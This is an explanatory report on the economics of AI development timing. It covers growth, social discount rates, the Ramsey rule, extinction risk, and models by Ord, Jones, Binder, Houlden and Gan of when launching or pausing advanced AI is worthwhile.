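With η at 1, the welfare loss grows by the same amount each year instead of compounding. With η at 2, it peaks after about 70 years and then shrinks, because people on the slower path eventually become so rich that more income would add little to their welfare. The loss of goods can therefore compound even when the loss of welfare doesn't. AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, illustrates Cowen's argument with our grandchildren's incomes in 70 years, which is almost exactly when the welfare loss peaks if η is 2. They would have twice our income at 1% growth and four times our income at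 2%.

Cowen accepts part of this. He writes that past some threshold of comfort, a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth. He puts more weight on other values, because he thinks richer societies are more creative and tolerant and give people more chances to discover things. Replying to Cowen, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College asked why he should support policies that make his grandchildren even wealthier, when they will be much better off than he is anyway. Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* suggests that once people have the basic necessities, each doubling of income might raise their welfare by only 1% or 2%.

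The same review criticizes Cowen for sometimes shifting from full weight on future welfare to full weight on future consumption. In a talk recorded in the Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen said he applies a zero discount rate to well-being and happiness, but not to money that people reinvest. On that version of his view, welfare figures matter more than income figures. Economists similarly correct for later people's wealth when they set a social discount rate.

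The correction has its own weakness, which is that with η at 2, consumption cannot raise a person's welfare past a ceiling. It is hard to know whether that ceiling would still hold if AI gave people things that no money can buy today, most obviously a much longer healthy life.

### Illness and poverty

A person who dies of a disease that earlier research would have cured loses as much in a rich society as in a poor one, and if anything more, because extra years are worth more to people who can live them comfortably. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to health could matter more for human well-being than its effect on total economic growth, and raises the possibility of several more decades of healthy life for the average person alive today.

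A delay in a single cure mostly harms people alive today or born soon, but a delay to all medical research would harm distant generations too. If research ran two years late, a treatment that would have arrived in 2090 would arrive in 2092, and the people it would have saved in those two years would die. The same would happen with each later treatment, for as long as there were diseases left to cure. How many deaths an AI slowdown would cause depends on its terms, since governments could exempt medical research, and on how much treatment speeds up when discovery does. New drugs would still have to go through human trials, which could limit how much sooner they reach patients.

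People who stay poor are the other exception, because the result that welfare losses shrink over time relies on people getting richer. With η at 2, a 17% cut in consumption causes a welfare loss fifty times as large for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $50,000, while with η at 1 the two losses are equal.

However, faster AI would help these people only if its benefits reached them, and some economists doubt they will. IMF and OECD officials have warned that countries without reliable electricity, digital networks and skilled workers may miss out. The World Bank sees AI as "a rare path to greater prosperity" for developing countries. The Korea Times' Oxford-based columnist expects the opposite, because AI eliminates the repetitive, low-cost jobs through which countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas began to grow rich. The columnist notes that chatbots threaten call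 centres that employ more than 17 million people, while Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with its growing population. If the columnist is right, a slowdown might give poor countries time to adjust.

### Ord on the value of advancing progress

All these calculations leave out how long humanity will last. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what we would gain by advancing every kind of progress by a year. He pictures quality of life as a curve that generally rises over time, and in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* he takes the value of the future to be the area under such a curve. Advancing progress shifts the curve to the left, so people are generally better off at any given date.

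But the curve must end somewhere. Let q(t) be the quality of life at time t, and suppose humanity ends at time T. The total value is then

∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

Humanity might end at a fixed date whatever people do, for example because of an asteroid or the death of the sun. In that case, advancing progress by a year means skipping a year at today's quality of life, q(0), and adding one at the final quality, q(T). The gain is roughly q(T) − q(0), which could be large.

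If progress itself brings about humanity's end, for example by exhausting resources or leading to a technology that soon destroys civilisation, then advancing progress by a year also brings the end forward by a year. Humanity follows the same curve without its first year, so the total falls by the value of that year, about q(0). Faster growth along the way doesn't change this result.

If humanity's end date is fixed, delaying progress by ten years adds ten years at today's quality of life and removes ten at the final quality. Suppose quality of life would rise steadily to ten times today's level over a century and then stay there. The net loss would equal 90 years at today's level. That is about 6% of humanity's total future quality of life if it lasts another 200 years, but less than 0.1% if it lasts 10,000. If progress determines when humanity ends, the end also comes ten years later, so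 the delay adds ten years at today's level and takes nothing away.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing against progress. He thinks economists have overlooked the question because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. Historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether progress will also shorten humanity's future. Progress might lengthen that future by protecting people against natural disasters, but Ord replies that the natural risk of extinction is small and that progress seems to be creating larger risks.

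Ord's result applies to shifting everything by the same amount of time. It doesn't show that stagnation would be better than progress, so it doesn't support stopping AI permanently. It also doesn't directly cover a slowdown in AI alone. If AI slowed while researchers kept working on safety and governments kept improving their institutions, some kinds of progress would move ahead of others, which Ord calls differential progress. That could change the shape of the curve and when it ends, and people would have to judge the slowdown by both effects.

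## Should a loss count for less because it comes later?

When Ord adds up quality of life over humanity's whole future, a good year in 2200 counts for as much as a good year now. Governments rarely weigh costs and benefits that way. When officials compare a cost today with a benefit decades away, they usually reduce the later figure by a certain percentage, called the social discount rate, for each year of delay. Small differences in this rate have very large effects over long periods. The table shows how much a future loss of $1 million counts for today at three rates.

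| Discount rate | Loss in 50 years | Loss in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $608,000 | $137,000 |
| 3% | $228,000 | $2,700 |
| 5% | $87,000 | $58 |

At 5%, it would not be worth spending $60 now to spare people a loss of $1 million in 200 years.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often work out the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher whose 1928 paper on saving lies behind it:

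r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is the curvature of utility. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later.

The formula can be derived by comparing an extra dollar given to someone today, who consumes c₀, with an extra dollar given to someone in t years, who consumes c₀e^(gt). If η is constant, the welfare a person gets from an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−η), so the dollar does e^(−ηgt) times as much good for the later person. A planner then multiplies that welfare by e^(−ρt) because it comes later. The combined weight is e^(−(ρ+ηg)t), equivalent to discounting the dollar at ρ + ηg a year.

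Suppose ρ is 0.5%, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, which makes r 2.5%. People in 50 years will be about 2.7 times as rich as we are, so an extra dollar will do them about 37% as much good. Pure time preference reduces that by roughly a fifth, so the dollar counts for 29 cents.

Most of the moral dispute is about ρ, because only ρ gives less weight to a later person's welfare than to ours. The growth term accounts for a dollar doing less for a richer person than for a poorer one, and it would apply just as well to two people alive today.

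### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey thought ρ should be zero. He called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments and blamed the habit on weak imagination. Cowen, whose case for growth is described earlier in this report, developed the argument with the philosopher Derek Parfit in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They imagine a 21-year-old who learns they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even with ρ at 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today.

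Cowen and Parfit accept that some later benefits deserve less weight, for instance because they may never arrive or because the people who receive them will be rich. But they argue that we should account for the uncertainty or the wealth directly, because neither increases by a fixed percentage every year, and some distant effects are more certain than near ones.

The dispute became prominent in climate policy after Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) contrasts Stern's central discount rate of 1.4% with the 4.5% that the economist William Nordhaus used for the long term. Climate damage of $1 million a century from now counts for about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

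Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to reflect how people behave in markets. If a government spends money on a project that returns 1.4% a year when it could have earned 4.5% elsewhere, future people might have been better off inheriting the proceeds of the other investment. This is a good argument for comparing investments, but it works only if somebody invests the money and passes it on, and no inheritance can compensate people for extinction.

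Discount rates inferred from behaviour also vary widely depending on which behaviour economists study. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, whereas models of whole economies typically use around 5%. Government bonds around the world returned an average of about 1.8% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2016, according to figures cited by Drupp and colleagues. All of this behaviour comes from living people, who are mostly deciding about their own money.

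The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a ρ of zero could require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. In a simple economy where savings earn a constant return r, a planner should save a share (r − ρ)/(ηr) of income. If ρ is zero, that share is 1/η, which is half of income when η is 2 and two-thirds when η is 1.5. When η is 1, the planner would save everything and nobody would ever consume.

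A modest ρ does little to solve this problem. With η at 1.5 and a 5% return, raising ρ to 1% only lowers the saving rate from 67% to 53%. It would take a ρ of about 3% to bring it down to a quarter. Cowen and Parfit propose limiting how much any generation has to give up, rather than pretending that later people matter less. This seems better, since it limits the sacrifice without giving distant deaths almost no weight.

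The remaining argument for ρ rests on special duties. Parents may put their own child ahead of a stranger's, and perhaps a generation may put its children and grandchildren ahead of people in 2500. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends a version of this idea in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022), where δ means what ρ means here. Evolution may help explain why people feel they should favor nearer descendants, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes and later descendants carry even less, but that wouldn't show that the feeling is a good guide to policy.

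Parfit thought special duties could justify giving more to those close to us, but not inflicting grave harm on others. He asked whether a government that expected nuclear tests to kill several people should move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners would die instead. If he is right, people today might give less weight to growth that distant generations miss, while giving full weight to a catastrophe that people today cause. But this distinction is hard to apply to AI, since a government that bans a safe technology is also doing something to later people, rather than merely declining to help them.

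### What experts recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 researchers, most of them economists, who had published work related to discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked each to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects lasting more than 100 years. They received 262 responses and used the numbers given in 185 of them.

| | Median | Mean | Range of answers |
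|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Curvature of utility (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
| Social discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

More than three-quarters of the experts found a social discount rate of 2% acceptable. They agreed much less about ρ. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose 0.1% or less, but a few high answers raised the mean.

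People can therefore agree on a 2% discount rate for different reasons. With growth of 1.6%, someone who sets ρ at zero and η at 1.25 gets the same rate as someone who sets ρ at 1.2% and η at 0.5. They would value an ordinary road or dam alike, but they would disagree about how much weight to give a disease that kills people in 2150, because the growth term concerns extra consumption and has little bearing on the loss of a life.

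Most of the experts also recommended a rate different from the one the Ramsey rule would give with their own numbers. In their comments, they wanted to allow for uncertainty, the growing scarcity of things like a clean environment, and fairness between generations. The survey asked about benefits already adjusted for risk, so the 2% is a rate for safe benefits and doesn't allow for the risk of a particular project.

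### The rates governments use

In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a discount rate based on people's preferences over time. Until 2026 the main rate was 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with η at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. The rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, according to the Treasury.

Lower rates are used over longer periods because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Averaging the weights in the first table gives a loss in 50 years about 35% of its face value, as if the rate were 2.1%. For a loss in 200 years, the average weight is about 7%, equivalent to a rate of 1.35%, because almost all of that weight comes from the case where 1% is right.

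Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended lowering the main rate to 3%. They kept ρ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and lowered expected growth to 1.5%. They then subtracted half a percentage point for the risk of rare economic disasters, since people have more reason to save when the future might be much poorer. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after looking at bond yields, other countries' guidance and a survey. They then added one percentage point because the benefits of a typical public project are largest when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

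The Treasury announced on 4 September that it would cut the discount rate to 3%, according to a Reuters report by Parashuraman. It updated its appraisal guidance, *The Green Book*, on 28 October. Freeman and Groom also recommended 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. On that schedule, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years counts for about £78,000 today, compared with £51,000 on the old schedule. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom would drop the standard rate and have officials assess the effects on welfare directly.

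American guidance on discount rates has changed with the party in power. In 2003, the White House budget office told federal agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%. The lower rate was based on the return on safe savings and the higher one on the return on private investment. The Biden administration replaced them with a main rate of 2% in 2023. In January 2025, Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 guidance. A loss of $1 million in 100 years counts for about $138,000 at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%.

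### Growth and collapse

Forgone income should count for less if the people who lose it will be rich anyway. If AI raised growth to 10% a year and η were 1, an extra dollar in 50 years would do less than 1% as much good as a dollar now. But the number of dollars lost to a two-year delay grows in proportion to income, so when η is 1 the welfare loss stays constant, as in the earlier example, and only ρ makes later losses count for less.

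Discounting for growth makes no sense after a collapse. With η at 1 and growth at 2%, the growth term cuts the weight of a dollar in 50 years to 37 cents. But if a catastrophe had left people with half of today's consumption, an extra dollar would do twice as much good as it does now, so its weight should be more than five times the standard figure. With η at 2, it should be about 29 times the standard figure. An official who applied the usual growth term to a measure for preventing the collapse would discount its benefits because of wealth that the collapse would destroy.

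Freeman and Groom recommend a partial correction for projects that help most when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. They would discount their benefits at 1.5% for the first 30 years and at lower rates after that. At those rates, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years counts for about £339,000 today. Their reasoning seems to apply to research that makes an AI catastrophe less likely or helps people recover from one.

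A lower discount rate is still a rough substitute for calculating the loss. The Ramsey rule compares small changes in consumption along a path the planner takes as given, but rapid AI progress or a catastrophe would change the path. Freeman and Groom similarly note that very large public projects may alter the economy's growth rate, and they recommend a full analysis of such projects' effects on welfare.

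Losses of life also need separate treatment. Britain's previous guidance discounted health at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%, on the grounds that health doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would convert health into money and discount it at the ordinary rate, but let its monetary value rise as people get richer. Under the old assumptions, the two methods give almost the same result, because a value that rises by 2% a year and is discounted at 3.5% falls by about 1.5% a year.

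### The chance that nobody will be there

Even people who think welfare matters equally whenever it occurs usually accept one reason for a positive ρ: humanity may not survive to enjoy a later benefit. If the chance of extinction is M each year, the chance that anyone is alive in t years is (1 − M)^t. Planners can allow for this by setting ρ equal to M. Stern's review used 0.1% for this reason, which implies roughly a 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. At 1% a year, the chance would be 63%.

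This discount makes sense for the losses from slower progress. If humanity dies out in 2060 for reasons unrelated to AI, nobody will be alive in 2100 to be poorer because of a slowdown in the 2020s. But when people are deciding whether to reduce the risk of extinction, their choice affects M, so treating M as fixed would assume an answer to the question they are trying to settle.

Counting the risk of extinction twice can greatly understate the benefit of reducing it. Suppose the population and its welfare stay constant, so that the value of the future depends only on how long humanity lasts. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, humanity can expect to last 100 years. A policy that permanently halves the risk adds another 100. But if officials calculate the extra chance of survival in each future year and then discount it at the original 1%, the policy appears to add fewer than 17 years.

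How long the danger lasts also matters. If the 1% yearly risk lasts for ten years and then disappears, there is about a 90% chance that people will exist in any later year. If it lasts for 200 years, the chance that humanity survives the whole period falls to 13%. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous mainly during a short period of development should therefore reduce the weight of all later years by about the same amount, rather than discounting them at a constant rate forever.

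### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner argue that greater fear of extinction can weaken people's incentive to prevent it. In their model, each year every person has a chance m of dying and humanity has a chance M of dying out. These risks are people's only reason to prefer the present. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M a year and doesn't care which of the two risks kills them. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts at roughly m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births equal deaths, that rate is roughly M.

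People who have children therefore still have reason to care about what happens after they die, because somebody they care about will be alive. Nothing preserves that reason if humanity goes extinct. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's point of view, which lies between the other two. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths.

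Suppose people live for about 80 years on average, so that their annual risk of dying individually (m) is 1.25%, and they come to believe that the annual risk of extinction (M) is 1% rather than 0.1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.3% to 2.2%. The rate for the person who cares about their descendants rises from 0.1% to 1%, so the value they place on a benefit in 100 years falls from 90% of its full value to 37%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who think extinction is more likely become less willing to invest for the long term, including in their own survival.

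They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk. This exception is large, because people usually support such measures for that reason. The model doesn't include spending on prevention, so it doesn't show how much people would choose to spend if they could lower M themselves.

A narrower version of the paradox still holds despite this objection. If the danger never goes away, halving a 1% yearly risk adds 100 years to humanity's expected future, while halving a 0.1% risk adds 1,000. The more dangerous the world is, the less people gain from the same proportional reduction. The opposite can be true of a danger that comes only once. In Jones's model of safety spending, where people who survive the AI transition live out their lives, a higher initial risk makes prevention more worthwhile.

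Growiec and Prettner theorize that warnings about AI make people more impatient, but they offer no data, and experiments would have to test whether this happens. They speculate that the only way to overcome the effect would be to convince people that some specific measure would work, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities or funding certain kinds of safety research.

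## When does the discount rate decide the comparison?

Discounting gives less weight both to the future that people lose through extinction and to the progress that later people miss because of a slowdown. A high discount rate therefore doesn't automatically favour speed or caution. Its effect depends on whether people are choosing between developing advanced AI now and never developing it, or between developing it now and developing it later, after more work on safety. Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish these choices, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats them separately in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When the choice is now or never, the discount rate may make no difference to the comparison, but when it is now or later, the rate can matter more than how much good AI would do.

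The calculations below measure welfare directly, so the relevant rate is pure time preference, ρ.

### Now or never

Ord noticed that ρ cancels out of the main model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and he worked out how far the result extends. He writes the value of the whole future as

V = ∫₀^∞ d(t) n(t) u(t) dt

Here n(t) is the number of people alive at time t, u(t) is the welfare of a typical person, and d(t) is the weight that welfare gets because of its date. If ρ is constant, d(t) equals e^(−ρt), but the weights can follow any other pattern. Welfare is zero when a person would be indifferent to living an extra year at that level.

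Suppose AI would multiply welfare at every date by the same number, k. Then k comes outside the integral, and the future with AI is worth kV. If humanity survives the development of AI with probability s, and otherwise dies out at once, going ahead has an expected value of skV. Never developing AI leaves people with V. The gamble breaks even when

skV = V, so s = 1/k

V cancels, which removes d(t) and n(t) as well. The gamble breaks even at a 50% chance of survival if AI would make life twice as good, and at 10% if it would make life ten times as good. Two planners who set ρ at 3% and 0.1% would value the future very differently, but they would accept and refuse the same gambles.

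The discount rate cancels out because extinction would take away life in the same years that AI would improve it. If a planner gives welfare in 2300 a hundredth of its full weight, the possible gains and losses in that year both shrink to a hundredth.

Ord thinks the result is in some ways obvious, because being willing to accept a 50% chance of death for a better life is arguably just what it means to value that life twice as much. Still, he finds it a little disconcerting that a tenfold improvement would be worth a 90% chance of extinction. The figure is so high partly because k measures welfare rather than income. Making people ten times as rich would usually raise k by much less than tenfold, so even an enormous boom might justify only a modest risk.

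The cancellation requires three conditions:

- AI improves welfare by the same proportion at every date.
- AI doesn't change the size of the population or the other risks that humanity faces.
- The total value of the future is finite.

Humanity can still face other dangers, however they vary over time, as long as AI doesn't change S(t), the chance of surviving them until time t. S(t) then multiplies the terms inside the integral and cancels in the same way. The total must also be finite. If nobody discounted and humanity lasted forever, the future could have infinite value with or without AI, and multiplying infinity by k or s would change nothing.

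Because n(t) drops out, the result is the same whether a planner adds up total or average welfare over time. It doesn't apply to views on which people who never exist lose nothing.

The same algebra works for a collapse that leaves survivors. If a catastrophe would leave people at every date with a share f of the welfare they would have had without AI, the gamble breaks even when the chance of success is s = (1 − f)/(k − f), and the discount rate still has no effect. With k at 10 and f at one half, the break-even chance is about 5%. If survivors' welfare were as far below zero as it would have been above zero without AI, f would be −1 and the break-even chance would be 18%.

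### When gains and losses come at different times

The result breaks down if humanity would eventually get the same benefits without AI. Suppose other kinds of progress would make life ten times as good a century from now, so AI only brings that improvement forward. For simplicity, let population and welfare otherwise stay constant. AI then improves only the next hundred years, while extinction would remove those years and everything after them. The gamble breaks even at

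s = e^(−100ρ) + (1 − e^(−100ρ))/k

With k at 10 and ρ at 3%, this comes to about 14%, so a planner would accept a risk of extinction as high as 86%. With ρ at 0.1%, the planner would accept at most about 9%. A planner who discounts heavily gives little weight to what humanity would lose after the first century. Jones also finds that a higher discount rate raises the acceptable risk when ordinary growth continues without AI, unless AI also lengthens people's lives.

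A catastrophe that comes late has a similar effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a common nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity, points out that early gains may outweigh even certain extinction later on if people discount the future. Suppose AI made life ten times as good for T years and then killed everyone, while life without AI would continue forever at today's level. The planner would choose AI if

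1 − e^(−ρT) > 1/k

T has to be only about three and a half years if ρ is 3%, but 105 years if ρ is 0.1%. Few people would trade humanity's whole future for four wonderful years, which is a good reason not to apply a 3% rate to welfare, even if it suits decisions about money.

But a high rate can also favour caution. Suppose the risk of extinction comes immediately, but AI takes 30 years to make life ten times as good. With ρ at 0.1%, the gamble breaks even at about a 10% chance of survival, much as before. With ρ at 3%, it breaks even at 21%, because the planner gives less weight to benefits that arrive after 30 years. The effect of discounting therefore depends on whether the benefits or the danger would come first.

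### Now or later

A break-even point is the most people should pay for something, but they may be able to get it for less. In Ord's example, a bottle of water might be worth a million dollars to someone dying of thirst, but paying that much would be a bad deal if a nearby shop sold water for a dollar. Similarly, if developers could build AI more safely by taking longer, people shouldn't accept a risk merely because it would be better than going without AI forever. Jones likewise says it may be best to delay using AI while the risk can still fall, and his calculations apply once it can't.

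Ord adds that the trade-off between years of delay and extinction risk does depend on discounting. A simple model shows how much.

If the population stays constant and a year of present-day life has a value of 1, a future like the present is worth 1/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. Suppose AI multiplies welfare by k from the day people launch it. If they launch it now and survive with probability s, the expected value is sk/ρ.

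If they wait D years, they first live through those years at today's level, which is worth (1 − e^(−ρD))/ρ. They then launch with a higher chance of survival, s′. Everything after the launch comes D years later, so it counts for e^(−ρD) times as much. After multiplying both sides by ρ, waiting is better if

(1 − e^(−ρD)) + e^(−ρD)s′k > sk

Rearranging gives the survival probability that the delay has to achieve:

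s′ > e^(ρD) × [s − (1 − e^(−ρD))/k]

Subtracting s from both sides gives the necessary improvement in a simpler form:

s′ − s > (e^(ρD) − 1)(s − 1/k)

Suppose AI would make life ten times as good, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a launch today, and the proposed delay is two years. If the discount rate ρ is 3%, then to be worthwhile the delay must raise the chance of survival by about 4.9 percentage points, removing almost half the risk. If ρ is 0.1%, an increase of about 0.16 points is enough.

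The last factor in the formula, s − 1/k, is how far the chance of survival exceeds Ord's break-even point. If s is exactly 1/k, launching today is no better than never launching, so people lose nothing by waiting, and any improvement in safety makes waiting worthwhile. The further s is above 1/k, the more people give up by waiting.

The table uses the same assumptions about k and s. Its last two columns show how long a delay could last before its harms outweighed its benefits.

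| Pure time preference (ρ) | Improvement in survival needed for a two-year delay | Longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk from 10% to 9% | Longest delay worth accepting to remove the risk entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.9 points | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1% | 1.6 points | 15 months | 12 years |
| 0.5% | 0.8 points | 2.5 years | 24 years |
| 0.1% | 0.16 points | 12 years | 118 years |

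At a low rate, a small reduction in risk therefore justifies a long delay. The experts surveyed in 2014 disagreed about ρ across this whole range, and their most common answer was zero. At zero, the value of the future is finite only if something else limits it. If humanity would last 10,000 years whatever people did, a two-year delay would need to improve the chance of survival by only about 1 in 6,000 to be worthwhile.

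The size of AI's benefits has much less influence than ρ on the choice of when to launch it. With ρ at 3%, a two-year delay needs an improvement of 2.5 points if AI would double welfare, and 5.6 points if the benefits were so large that present-day welfare was negligible in comparison. Going from a doubling of welfare to an unlimited gain therefore roughly doubles the improvement needed, while raising ρ from 0.1% to 3% multiplies it by about 30. When the choice is between AI now and no AI ever, k determines the answer and ρ has no effect.

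The discount rate also matters to the claim that losses from delay compound. Suppose welfare keeps growing after AI arrives, and a delay moves the whole growth path back by D years. At a discount rate of ρ, the delay multiplies the path's discounted value by e^(−ρD), whatever the path's shape, as long as the total is finite and humanity has no fixed end date. A two-year delay then loses about 5.8% of the value of the future with AI when ρ is 3%, or 0.2% when ρ is 0.1%, minus the value of the two years people spend waiting. Faster growth increases this loss in absolute terms, but it increases the loss from extinction in the same proportion. A delay that permanently lowered the growth rate would cause a larger loss.

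### What the example leaves out

This illustrative example leaves out some harms of waiting. It adds up the welfare of a population of constant size, so each death during the delay is offset by the birth of a new person. It doesn't count the deaths that AI-assisted medicine might have prevented. Those deaths are central to Bostrom's model, which considers only people already alive. In that model, a higher discount rate can favour either a later launch or an earlier one.

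The example also leaves out background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity while people wait. If AI wouldn't affect that risk, planners can include it in ρ, as Stern did. But a safe and powerful AI might protect people against engineered pandemics or nuclear war, in which case waiting would leave them exposed for longer.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out how long to wait in that case. He sets pure time preference aside and assumes that all that matters is whether humanity survives to enjoy the benefits of AI. Humanity must survive both the wait and the launch, so its overall chance is the product of the two probabilities. Waiting another year raises that product if it improves the chance of a safe launch by a greater proportion than the yearly background risk. The best time to launch is when the two are equal.

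In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, which would take about 23 years if it started at 10%. The background risk makes waiting less worthwhile, just as ρ does in the earlier example.

Binder also notes that most governments and companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and that each of them faces more danger than humanity does. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would launch AI at a risk of about 9%. Perversely, publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase the risk of extinction. The technique might make AI just safe enough for a threatened government to launch it, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

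### How quickly waiting makes AI safer

So far, the delay and the improvement in safety have been fixed in advance. In practice, people can stop waiting when further delay no longer seems worthwhile. For a very short delay, the condition in the earlier example implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch rises by more than ρ(s − 1/k) per year.

Suppose the risk starts at 10%, AI would again make life ten times as good, and safety research reduces the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year. With ρ at 3%, people should launch immediately. With ρ at 1% they should wait two years, at 0.5% about eight and a half years, and at 0.1% about 24 years. If the risk instead fell at 50% a year, the best delay would be about 16 months with ρ at 3% and eight years with ρ at 0.1%. Faster safety research thus narrows the disagreement between people who discount heavily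 and those who barely discount, because the remaining risk soon becomes too small to justify many more years of waiting.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary on Jones's paper, finds a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Running an advanced AI system in this model raises growth to 30% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%, while the rest of the economy keeps growing at 2%. In most cases Houlden tried, the pause did more harm than good. It helped only when the curvature of utility was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. The gains reached 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, while the losses were around 0.4%.

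Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the risk kept falling throughout the pause, and a lower discount rate made that length considerably longer. The exact lengths are unreliable because, as Houlden reported in August 2025, the code had sometimes settled on an answer that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Houlden also reported that pausing came out as the best option in more cases once the code was corrected.

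Both examples assume a pause brings a small or gradual improvement. If the improvement is very large, the discount rate hardly matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Following a judgement by the AI Futures Project, Gan sets the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75% if development goes at full speed. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to 15%, provided the company uses the pause to move the computing power used for capability research to safety research.

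With k at 10 and ρ at 3%, the formula for a delay implies that a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of survival by half a percentage point. In Gan's scenario the improvement is 60 points, so even a planner who discounted welfare at 100% a year would choose the pause.

Gan's results depend on how much safety research achieves, which he says nobody has measured. He weighs the benefit of learning against the danger of leaving existing AI systems in use for longer. At the start of his scenario, a month of intensive safety research removes over 100 times as much danger as the extra month adds. By about month 17 of the 18, existing systems are so dangerous, and so little development remains, that a pause increases the overall risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause at any time would increase the risk. Launching without a pause would then be better at every positive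 discount rate, provided that launching AI was better than never having it.

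## How much extinction risk do economic models accept for faster growth?

The calculations in the last section assumed that AI would multiply welfare by two or by ten. Economic models instead assume that AI makes consumption grow faster, then calculate how much welfare this adds and the largest extinction risk worth accepting for it. The results range from almost any risk to less than 1 in 10,000, and much of the difference comes from η, the curvature of utility.

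Jones set out the best-known of these models in a November 2023 working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. He later joined Anthropic's research arm, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a page from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford.

### How long would a planner run dangerous AI?

In Jones's first model, a planner has an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner decides how many years, T, to run the system before switching it off for good. Consumption grows only while the system is running. Jones says the risk figure is made up, and he chose a high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

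To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk, and survivors then consume c₀e^(gT) every year forever, where c₀ is today's consumption and g is the growth rate with AI. With N people, the planner maximises

e^(−δT) × N u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice, as in Ord's more general result.

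Another year of AI adds g to everyone's consumption but brings a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones uses the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the welfare a person gets from one more unit of consumption. The planner should keep the AI running as long as δ × v(c) is less than g.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. The first year of AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, an expected loss worth about 6% of a year's consumption, and raises consumption by 10%, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner stops when v reaches 10, where the expected loss equals the gain.

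How soon that happens depends on η. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), v rises by one each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold, so consumption must grow 55-fold for v to rise from 6 to 10. With η = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| η | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
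|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

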